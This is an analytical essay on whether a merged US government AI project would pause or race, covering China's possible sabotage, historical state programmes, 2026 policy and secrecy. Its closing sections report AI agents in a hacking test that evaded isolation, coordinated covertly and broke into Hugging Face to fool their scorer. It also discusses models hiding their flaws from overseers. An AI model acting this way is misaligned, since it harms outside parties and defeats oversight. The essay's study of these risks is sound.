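A merger is riskier if China is mostly interested in AI for factories and hospitals than if it is already racing as fast as it can, because it could respond by moving chips, money and researchers to frontier models. It could also merge its competing labs, which include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Forethought thinks an American merger might prompt China to do this, and that China might merge its labs faster and more efficiently. Rendall and colleagues worry that China could feel compelled to race if American talk of a race takes hold.

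China's access to chips limits its AI development. Forethought acknowledges that, contrary to its own view, centralising could lengthen the American lead if China doesn't have enough compute to compete. Its best guess is that centralising would probably intensify racing between the two countries, though it calls the overall effect very unclear.

Slowing China down would lengthen the lead more than merging the American labs would, at least on the invented numbers. If the United States stayed at its present rate and China's fell to 0.8, China's 17 months of work would take just over 21, and the lead would be a little over 11 months, compared with 10.3 months from a merger that causes no delay and provokes no response. It would also push China's date back instead of bringing it forward, which is Harris and Harris's aim in proposing to delay China before doing anything else. Tighter chip controls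 wouldn't require a merger, but some of the harsher ways to slow China might start a conflict.

### A lead worth attacking

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions people use to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. A decisive advantage would have to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, so China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. A cyberattack or a limited conventional strike would risk war, but Beijing might consider waiting worse.

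They see three ways the United States could avoid this. China might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. Washington might hide the project, which is hard because it needs as much electricity as a large city. Or China might expect to win, but then the two countries must be so close that there is no margin left for safety.

The last possibility is the most troubling for anyone who wants a merger in order to pause, because the pause needs a long American lead, and on this argument a long lead is what would make China want to attack. Spying creates a similar problem. If China can steal the model weights, the lead disappears, and if it can't, it has one fewer peaceful way to keep up.

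*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts sabotage rather than open war. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think each superpower can already disable the other's most threatening AI projects and would do so if it felt endangered. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. China might begin by reading the staff's messages, then have insiders tamper with the training data or weights, or have hackers quietly spoil a training run. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power stations, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally a wider conflict.

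Hendrycks and colleagues reject the Manhattan Project model because they see no reason for China to wait for it to succeed. They picture a compound in the desert that satellites can easily spot, with many Chinese nationals on its staff. Putting the data centres underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction, cost several hundred billion dollars, and still leave them exposed to insiders and hackers. Five labs with data centres all over the country would be harder to stop all at once, though easier to steal from.

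Sabotage could also shorten the lead. If hackers ruined a training run and set the project back three months, they would do as much damage to the lead as the merger delay. The engineers might never learn the cause, because training runs often disappoint for other reasons.

Someone who wants AI to slow down might still welcome a standoff. Hendrycks and colleagues think it could postpone superintelligence, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which considers a similar regime, notes that the threat alone might lead countries to hold back. But this kind of slowdown doesn't require merging the American labs, and a merger would more likely test whether the threat was serious.

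### Reasons to doubt the threat

Rendall and colleagues agree that a race could lead to war, but they doubt that China would strike early. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and leaders may well dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not be able to stop a large project, and it's hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

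They also cite James Fearon, a political scientist who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence. If he's right, China has less reason to attack, but the United States also has less reason to race, because building superintelligence first wouldn't let either country dominate the other, although a country could still misjudge this in a crisis.

American companies have been openly trying to build superintelligence for years, and there is no well-known case of China sabotaging one of their training runs. This is only limited evidence that China would not sabotage a merged project. Well-executed sabotage would look like an ordinary failure, and no company has had the government's open backing, so a merged project might worry Beijing more than private companies with the same chips do.

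Katzke and Futerman favor restraint by both countries. They see the choice as a trust dilemma (also called an assurance game). In their illustrative numbers, both countries get 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. A country that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With those payoffs, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that China will too. If racing alone were worth 9, the chance would have to be more than one in two. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the view of those who favor racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether winning would be worth much, given the risks of war and of losing control of the AI.

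A merger intended to pause AI would threaten China less than one intended to win, but China would have trouble telling them apart. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is more plausible when a country can't credibly promise not to use AGI for domination. Even if the project's first director wanted to pause, the next president could appoint one who didn't. Inspections might help if both countries agreed to them, but an American announcement of a pause probably wouldn't help on its own.

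### A race is hard to call off

Aschenbrenner's plan is to build a healthy lead and then use part of it for safety, which requires the project to get through all this and still be ready to stop. Rendall and colleagues doubt several parts of the plan. Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China won't start a preventive war while America pulls ahead, and that Washington could then either frighten Beijing into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the regime without intolerable losses.

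Forethought warns that if the government justifies the merger as the way to beat China to AGI, it may find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a longer lead. Suppose the merger lengthens the lead from 7 months to 10.3. If separate labs under ordinary regulation would have used half of their lead for a pause, they would have paused for 3.5 months. If the project's supporters in Congress let it use only a third of the longer lead, it would pause for 3.4 months. When the director asked to pause, the government's reasons for hurrying would still be on record, and China would be closer to AGI than when the project began.

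## Would a government use the project to slow down or to speed up?

If the labs merged into a government project and staff found something alarming in the newest model, the director would have to ask officials in Washington for six months to study it. Their answer would depend partly on who held office and partly on how the government had set up the project, because some features of a state project make it easier to slow down and others push it to hurry.

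### The case for a slower project

A state project needn't answer to investors, so it could more easily leave chips idle. It would also have a single director accountable for it. If an AI from one of five labs caused a disaster, that lab's chief executive could say that a rival would have built the same thing a few weeks later. The project's director would have no American rival to point to, and so would have more reason to be careful.

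In the comments on the Forethought note by Davidson and Hadshar, one reader compares building a powerful AI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are disastrous. If each draw carries a 5 per cent risk and five labs draw once each, the chance of at least one disaster is about 23 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single project that draws once. But a director who trained five such models in a row would bring the risk back to 23 per cent, so the merger helps only if the project takes fewer risks. One of the note's authors replies that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that a lab with a working method could share it with the others.

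John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the note had missed the most important consideration, that centralising would probably "massively slow down" progress. Supporters of this view point to nuclear fusion. In the 1960s many groups were trying many designs and learning quickly. Then a faction that wanted to build one very large tokamak, a doughnut-shaped reactor, won most of the government money for about half a century, and progress became very slow. Another reader suspects that fusion just needed better magnets and electronics, and that the field centralised because the problem was hard. The usual counterexample is the Manhattan Project, which was centralised and very fast. But it didn't merge existing projects, because hardly anyone in the West was working on a bomb before the government paid for it. AI today, with several rich groups already competing, looks more like fusion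 in the 1960s.

Even if Wentworth is right, bureaucracy is a poor way to make AI safer. Davidson and Hadshar don't favour it, because it slows everything and makes people less competent at the work that matters. In the hypothetical race with China, the United States had ten months of work left and China had 17. If bureaucracy cut the American pace by a fifth, the United States would finish in 12.5 months and its lead would shrink from seven months to 4.5. The project would lose that time gradually instead of keeping it for when a dangerous model appeared. Bureaucracy would also slow the alignment staff. The benefits would go mostly to people outside the project, such as academic safety researchers and legislators, who would have a little longer to prepare.

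Bureaucratic delays also tend to shrink once a government thinks something is urgent. Fermi had to wait months for his $6,000, but within days of taking over the Manhattan Project in September 1942, General Leslie Groves had secured the top priority rating for its supplies. The DX rating that the U.S.-China Commission wants for AI would give it similar priority.

### The case for a faster one

Governments usually set up crash programmes to speed work up. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye argues that a new Manhattan Project isn't feasible because the talent and leadership are already in private companies. He proposes a partnership like the one that produced Covid vaccines, with the goal of building an AI that could compress ten years of machine-learning research into one. He is certain that the right coordination could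 achieve this within a year. The government would set targets and tests, coordinate the compute and keep foreign spies out, but he lists no conditions under which work should stop.

People also come to depend on a large programme. Apollo employed about 400,000 people at its peak, most of them at contractors. A merged AI project would have chip suppliers, power companies and building firms depending on it, along with members of Congress with construction sites in their districts. A six-month halt to training needn't stop construction, but a long slowdown would make the construction hard to justify.

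Accountability can also work against caution. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the government's war mobilisation office, warned President Roosevelt that the bomb project had cost nearly $2 billion with no assurance of a result, and that a failure would bring relentless investigation. The director of an AI project would also have to worry about having nothing to show for the money, and a pause produces very little to show. Nobody would see a disaster that the pause prevented, but everybody would notice if China caught up in the meantime.

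The director would also answer to the President. Davidson and Hadshar point out that the President has limited time, so the fewer AI projects there are, the more closely the government can be involved in each. That would help if the President were cautious. Shortly before President Trump's second term, one reader of their post, who had been drafting a similar one, wrote that he had stopped weighing the upsides of a single project because he expected Trump to appoint someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers.

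### Two bombs

The Manhattan Project is a good test of whether a state project stops when its original reason disappears. Fear of a German bomb was a large part of why it began. In late November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of American soldiers and scientists who followed the front line looking for German nuclear research, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, heard at about the same time that the Germans had given up, and left at the end of the year. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience.

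Rotblat wrote four decades later that many of his colleagues stayed because they were curious to see whether the calculations were right. Some stayed because they thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others because they feared for their careers. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place on 16 July. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, testified in 1954 that the laboratory had never worked harder to speed up than after the German surrender.

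The Manhattan Project had a new reason to continue, because the United States was still fighting Japan. An AI project meant to beat China would start with some of the doubts about its rival that the Manhattan Project met only near its end, because the evidence that China is racing towards superintelligence is already thin. If good intelligence later confirmed that Beijing mainly wanted AI for its factories, the staff would still want to see whether the next model worked.

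Expert warnings did not stop the United States from building the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Two months later the committee of scientists advising the Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by Oppenheimer, considered an all-out effort to build this far more powerful weapon. All eight members present opposed it. Six wrote that the United States should never make such a bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the President to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. The commissioners also opposed the bomb, by three votes to two. On 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that work on it would continue. By most accounts the deciding meeting lasted only a few minutes, and Truman wanted to know whether the Russians could build one. The United States tested its first hydrogen device on 1 November 1952.

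Truman may have been right about the Russians. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Still, the government asked its best-qualified advisers about the hydrogen bomb, and within three months of their telling it not to proceed, it went ahead. In 1954 it took away Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because he had opposed the bomb. An alignment researcher on a government project who knew this history might hesitate to recommend a pause.

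### A fire and a budget

NASA flew no astronauts for more than 20 months after a fire during an Apollo launch rehearsal killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee on 27 January 1967. Before crewed flights resumed with Apollo 7 on 11 October 1968, engineers redesigned the hatch, changed the cabin's atmosphere on the launch pad and removed much of the flammable material. The pause came during a race with the Soviet Union, despite the programme's public deadline and a President who had been among its strongest supporters.

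But NASA stopped only the most dangerous part of its program, crewed flight. It flew three uncrewed missions during those 20 months, including the first flight of the Saturn V rocket, and it still landed people on the Moon before the end of the decade. The AI equivalent would be to keep training new models but stop releasing them, which would do little for lab A if it is worried about what the next model might do inside the lab. NASA was also lucky that its rival stopped crewed flights for much of the same period. After a cosmonaut died in a crash landing in April 1967, the Soviet Union sent nobody into space until October 1968.

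Budget cuts ended the Apollo programme. NASA cancelled one of the planned landings in January 1970 and two more that September, and the last crew returned from the Moon in December 1972. By then the United States had won the race. The programme's 400,000 jobs weren't enough to save the last missions, though many contractors moved on to the space shuttle, which President Nixon approved in 1972.

Nixon also ended a secret weapons programme. In November 1969 he renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, without waiting for an accident or a treaty. His advisers had persuaded him that germ weapons added little to a country with nuclear ones, and that developing them might encourage poorer countries to do the same, where they would be more dangerous.

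Operation Warp Speed, the Covid vaccine partnership, is a more recent example from Laye's own model. It helped pay for several vaccines at once. Although the programme was in a great hurry, AstraZeneca's American trial stopped for more than six weeks in September and October 2020 after a volunteer fell ill, and Johnson & Johnson's stopped for 11 days in October for a similar reason. The illnesses were unexplained and might have had nothing to do with the vaccines. The pauses happened partly because other companies' trials kept going, so nobody had to choose between caution and having a vaccine. A single AI project that trained one model at a time would face that choice.

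These are a few famous cases, and someone else might choose others. In these cases, state projects paused or stopped when someone was visibly hurt, when the state had already won and the money looked better spent elsewhere, or when leaders decided that what they were building wasn't worth having. They didn't stop because the original enemy dropped out or because experts predicted harm. A warning about a misaligned model would usually resemble the experts' advice of 1949. The harm would be in the future, specialists would disagree about how likely it was, and someone would ask whether the Chinese could do it. Greenblatt's Plan B, in which the government gains a year or more and uses it for safety, depends on a President answering that question differently than Truman did.

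### Washington since 2025

The government's closest thing to a Manhattan Project for AI so far is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order likened it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Department of Energy is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, use them to train AI models, and automate parts of research with AI agents. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies remain separate and train their own frontier models. But the mission, which is meant to speed up science, gives them a working relationship with the department that Harris and Harris would put in charge of a merged project.

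A much more direct test of the government's attitude came on 12 September 2026, when Amodei called for the industry to pace itself. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported him. Two days later, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the President's answer that whoever wins with AI wins. He called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026), and said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that he regards leadership in AI as central to the contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible in order to keep it.

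So the heads of three leading labs were asking for a slower pace and Trump was refusing. On the earlier invented numbers, a merger made a pause more likely only if the government's probability of pausing was above a threshold somewhere between 0.33 and 0.58. We can't infer from Trump's answer to a general appeal what he would do about a specific, frightening model, and officials did hold up Fable 5 in June. But even a third would be a generous estimate of the probability that the present government would pause.

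On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, named after the term he now prefers for AI, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Technology companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September. The Force is to coordinate the federal effort "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (Mint, *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*) and to protect the interests of Americans. Its other members are the chair of the Federal Trade Commission; the head of the government's personnel office, a former managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; and Emil Michael, the research chief of the Pentagon, which is still in court with Anthropic.

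The Force isn't a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026), and has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role, so its report is due on about 1 February 2027. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He sounds stricter about accidents. On 17 October he said that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests, and Clayton told the company to help the organisations affected and prevent it from happening again. The Force is considering mandatory incident reports. But he also said that the government should stay informed without "holding people back",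 which suggests a policy of fixing accidents without slowing development.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to handle AI crimes and misuse by foreign states. It will also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to the founding memorandum, quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

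Trump's most recent statements are a little less one-sided. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements, and that "we have to be very careful" in managing them. He then rejected any regulation that would stifle it, though news outlets differ on which kind he meant. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* has "robust regulation". The first would rule out an international body but might leave room for strict American rules. The second would rule out both, and fits better with what he said in September. On 20 November he said that he and President Xi had agreed to "some joint guardrails" on AI, but didn't say what they were, according to the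 Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies* (2026).

At the same news conference he threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad, because he thinks China would take them over. Business Standard reports that days earlier the Commerce Department had required data-centre operators in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to get an American licence before giving Chinese customers remote access to advanced chips. Both measures are meant to help America beat China in AI, but they would also keep more of the world's AI chips where a later President could order them shut down, much as a merger would.

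### A project too dangerous to start

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, makes the strongest case that a national project would use its advantages to speed AI up. Its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares four futures. In one, the US government takes increasingly direct control of American AI development, perhaps by centralising it, and tries to stop other countries from advancing. The project automates AI research, builds systems far more capable than human experts, and may then use them to gain a decisive military advantage and impose its terms on everyone else. MIRI's technical governance team, which wrote the paper, thinks this is a likely choice for Washington and carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

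The argument is mostly about time. Nobody knows how to control the goals of a system much smarter than people, and such a system might convincingly pretend to be aligned. Developers can notice and solve this problem only if they move slowly. If the solution takes years or decades, a project with a lead of months can't wait for it and will solve only the easiest problems. Meanwhile, the project alarms China, which may race or attack.

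The team lists seven ways for the project to fail. China could overtake it, terrorists could get hold of its technology, or it could start a war. It could also run out of chips or ideas, build a misaligned AI, fail to turn its lead into a decisive advantage, or be used for an authoritarian takeover. The team gives no probabilities. As an illustration, if the project had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each failure, and the seven were independent, it would have a 48 per cent chance of avoiding them all. That figure overstates the danger, because a project that merely ran out of chips would do little harm. On the same assumptions, the chance of avoiding terrorists getting the technology, war, misalignment and an authoritarian takeover would be 66 per cent.

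The paper grades the risks in four possible futures. It rates a national project "high" for loss of control, war and the lock-in of a bad political order, and "low" for misuse by outsiders. It rates the present arrangement, in which the government mostly leaves the companies alone, "high" for loss of control and misuse but "medium" for war and lock-in. By these grades, a national project would make misuse by outsiders such as terrorists less likely, but it would increase the risks of war and lock-in and would not reduce the risk of losing control, which most worries people who want a slowdown.

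Davidson and Hadshar also lean against a single project, but for a different reason. They put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many of their readers would, and worry more that a small group could use the only powerful AI project to seize permanent control. A pause would delay a leader who was tempted to do this. Someone who thinks a misalignment disaster is much more likely could accept their description of a single project and still want one, provided it would really stop development.

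MIRI's team concedes several points to that position. It says that centralising AI development might make a later halt simpler, because fewer developers would have to coordinate, and that a project which found its strategy too dangerous could switch to designing the technology to enforce a halt. It also suggests that bureaucracy, civilian advisers and cautious leaders might restrain racing. However, it uses "national project" to mean one that races, so the grades apply much more to Aschenbrenner's plan than to a merger meant to pause AI development. The dispute is about whether Washington would ever set up a merger for that purpose. The team doubts that a project's leaders would easily give up what they had built, since changing course might cost them their power.

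The same doubt applies to the team's own preference, an international agreement to build the means of halting frontier AI everywhere and, eventually, to use them. A President who wouldn't let his own project pause is unlikely to sign a worldwide moratorium. The team would probably reply that building the means doesn't require anyone to agree yet that a halt is necessary, and that a government can work on tracking chips and securing model weights for ordinary national security reasons. The US government is already doing some of this. Merging the labs for one reason and then using the merged project for another is much harder.

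### After an accident, or an election

Officials can change their minds. Garekar thinks that significant American safety legislation is unlikely until there has been a major incident, which implies that it might be possible afterwards. In the discussion of the Forethought note, one of its authors argues that strong evidence of AI systems scheming against their developers by default would change the attitudes of everyone from engineers to regulators, whether or not the labs had merged. The reader he was answering expects the evidence to be murky and people to interpret it differently. The Apollo 1 fire of 1967 supports the first view, because three men had died in the capsule and nobody could argue that it was safe.

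The incidents of 2026 so far suggest that the government would use the project to speed up. AI agents from several labs broke into outside organisations, and OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal, among other sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The US government responded with a task force, a plan for incident reports and a firm instruction to patch the holes. Nobody died, and a worse accident might produce a different response, though not necessarily a slowdown. If Washington blamed an accident on careless companies, it might take them over and then feel safe enough to continue. If the accident involved a Chinese model, Washington would probably speed up.

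November's elections could matter too. Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats, according to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, written when 25 House races and two Senate races were still open. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) expects the new majorities to investigate the AI companies' dealings with the administration. But even if Democrats won every open race, they would have 277 House seats, short of the 290 needed to override a veto, so they couldn't impose a slowdown on Trump without Republican votes. It is also unclear how many Democrats want one.

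Congress could cut the project's funding, as it did Apollo's, but that would be less likely to help here. In Harris and Harris's design, public money pays only for the careful half of the project, so cutting it would defund that half and leave the capabilities work alone.

A new President would have more power to slow the project than a new Congress would. Nixon inherited Apollo and the germ weapons program from earlier Presidents, and in his first two years he let Apollo shrink and ended the weapons program. Leaders give up a predecessor's project more easily than their own. But Trump's successor takes office on 20 January 2029, and Aschenbrenner expects the national project to begin between late 2026 and 2028. A project that started in early 2027 with ten months of work left would finish more than a year before the new President took office.

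## What would secrecy do to safety work and outside checks?

A director who got permission to pause would still have to protect the model under study from theft. In the hypothetical race where China is seven months behind, a six-month pause would use up most of the US lead. If a spy copied the weights in the first week, China could build on the same model while the Americans waited. Governments also keep their weapons secret, and many supporters of a single project see advanced AI as a weapon. The project would therefore almost certainly be secret, and so would its safety evaluations.

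### What there is to steal

In the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares a theft of the weights to the Nazis getting an exact copy of every bomb made at Los Alamos. Harris and Harris think the thief could even end up ahead, because it would have both its own discoveries and the stolen ones, and would have saved the money for training. The Americans could keep some advantage if they had more chips to run the model on.

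The project would also have to guard its methods. Harris and Harris say that in ten minutes one expert could teach another a trick that saves billions of dollars and months of experiments. The research organisation RAND explains that such insights are harder to protect than weights because a lab can lock its weights up in one place, but its insights are in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Protecting these insights means controlling what staff say and to whom.

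A pause makes theft more damaging, because the stolen weights remain the project's newest. Suppose the project has a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of losing its newest weights in any month. Over a six-month pause, the chance of a theft is about 26 per cent. A project that kept training would run the same risk, but weights stolen in the first month would be out of date by the sixth.

### What Gladstone found

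Harris and Harris of Gladstone AI concluded in 2025 that China had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. One researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab. A former OpenAI researcher described two security holes at the company. One could expose the weights of its most valuable model. He thought the other, which testers had already logged, would have let any employee copy the weights off the servers unnoticed. He said the company left both open for months, and he didn't know whether it ever fixed them.

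They also toured a data centre with former special forces soldiers. One soldier estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's security lead said repairs would take at least six months.

Nearly all of this comes from anonymous interviews, and Harris and Harris blacked out many of the details. They admit they have no specific information about which Chinese companies hold stolen secrets. In April 2026 the US government still found a leading Chinese model about eight months behind, which is odd if Beijing could take the best weights whenever it liked, though China might lack the chips to make much use of a stolen model or might keep it for its own agencies. Harris and Harris say most labs have improved their security somewhat, and Anthropic has since built restricted clusters for its most sensitive models.

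But the labs don't claim to be safe from a determined state. According to Hashim, in *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky said in 2026 that stopping states from stealing weights would take "extreme" measures, which seemed to him incompatible, in the near term, with developing AI at high speed. People who want to slow AI down need not object to the measures for that reason.

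Supporters of a merger should worry about losing researchers to security vetting. Harris and Harris want the project to monitor employees' communications, inspect their phones, investigate their families and travel, and move research to remote sites. They say that many frontier researchers are Chinese nationals and that Beijing puts pressure on people with relatives in China. They accept that the project would lose some of its best staff through strict vetting. A researcher who failed the vetting couldn't examine the model, however good they were at alignment.

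Government secrecy also fails sometimes. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) recounts that Los Alamos didn't appear on maps and families arrived there under code names, but the Soviet Union still got the bomb's secrets. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the F-35 fighter as a later example. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the plane's intellectual property alone, but China stole many of the designs.

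### One target or five

Forethought thinks a single project would have better security than separate labs, other things being equal. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, perhaps fewer models to guard, and more money, and it could use the government's security experts. But some of the risk grows with the number of employees and buildings, so a very large project could be easier to get into than several small ones. It would also be a more tempting target, and attacks might start before its defences were ready.

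The government could give the labs much of the same protection against theft without merging them, by supplying security or setting high standards and making the companies pay. Forethought is therefore unsure whether centralising would make theft less likely. It suspects that a merger would do more to keep model weights from terrorists and weak states than from China, which has the skill to break in and would have a stronger motive to try. China matters most for a pause, because few other thieves could use a stolen model to build a better one.

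### A few dozen people

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, argued against secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025). He guessed that companies usually announce a frontier capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep it secret longer, because they would fear a public backlash, rivals speeding up, and being shut down. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they thought Congress might cut off its funding.

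AI systems would do more and more of the research, so the project could manage with few people. Kokotajlo expects a few dozen people to work on making the newest system trustworthy and checking whether it is. An equally small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. That group might have to decide, for example, whether to spend a lot of time and money retraining a model so that people could read its thoughts, without knowing whether the method would work. Officials would hesitate to ask outside experts, since each one might leak.

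He compares this with the question physicists faced before the first atomic test of whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, argued for a while and concluded that the test was safe. He expects equally serious arguments inside an AGI project, but with fewer calculations and more speculation.

His main worry is faults that make a model try to hide them. Engineers can fix the others as they turn up, but a single hidden fault could be catastrophic in a system that is more capable than its overseers and has access to everything. He expects several such faults in a hurried project and thinks the small group would most likely end up with a misaligned AGI that it believed was aligned. His rough odds don't add much, because they total 95 per cent and include two categories that his list of failures doesn't define.

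A merger designed for a pause would avoid part of this problem. Six months without a new training run would give the staff time to think, and the project could bring together the alignment researchers of every lab, probably several hundred people. But they could help only if they had access to the newest model, and security officers like to keep the number of people with access small.

Kokotajlo used to think that openness was dangerous because announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China will find out what is happening even if the American public doesn't. He notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. The claim that rivals will race anyway is the weakest part of his argument, because there is little evidence that China is racing at full speed, and an American announcement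 could still persuade it to start. But a merger would weaken one reason for secrecy, because the project would have no American competitors to tip off.

### The victim found it first

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Some of its tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the AI agents taking the test from the internet and from one another, but they found ways round both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, give these dates:

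| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then rebuilds the affected server and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
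| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the Hugging Face attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits responsibility |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had found and stopped the intrusion itself, hired outside forensic specialists and told law enforcement, but still didn't know whose model was responsible. Reuters' sources said OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) says OpenAI learned its model was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they no longer worked. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its own security team had discovered the activity. Both accounts can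 be true if the alert came from inside OpenAI and the explanation came from outside.

The late-May sighting is the best evidence for Kokotajlo's argument. Someone at OpenAI had seen the warning signs six weeks before the attack, but the people who led the July response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. If information failed to reach the people who needed it inside an ordinary company, this would probably happen more often in a project that limited each team to what it needed to know.

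The incident is weaker evidence about outside checks. Hugging Face caught the intruders because they were on its servers, and no outsider would have caught a model that only misled its examiners inside the lab. Outsiders contributed an explanation afterwards.

### Who investigated

OpenAI investigated itself, with help from the security company CrowdStrike, and asked METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (the Greenblatt of Plan B) describe the terms of that study in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked at OpenAI for six days without payment from the company and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. They could publish the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI's own investigation and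 planned fixes were out of scope.

Wijk and colleagues' findings changed the public account of the attack. OpenAI had said in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it. About 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI's August account, published the same day as these findings, also describes agents that had the answers and kept attacking because they feared the scorer would reject them. This matters for safety work because developers have to correct a group of agents that tried to deceive the test, which is a more serious fault than looking up answers.

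The public still didn't get everything. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt that researchers gave the agents and is less technical than Hugging Face's. Republican Senator Josh Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" and sent the company 16 questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about the restrictions on the independent investigators.

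### The same week in a classified project

A classified project might have prevented the attack. The agents reached the internet through a server that fetched software packages for them, whereas the strictest standard that Harris and Harris discuss requires a completely isolated network. Security measures against spies would also help contain agents. This is an advantage of a state project, though the government could demand the same isolation from private labs.

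If the agents had got out anyway, Hugging Face would still have found them and told the public, since it would have had no secrets to keep. The FBI would then have been looking for an attacker that belonged to its own government. OpenAI admitted responsibility the day after it linked the attack to its agents. A classified project could have told Hugging Face privately, or told nobody, and the public might still think an unknown criminal had done it.

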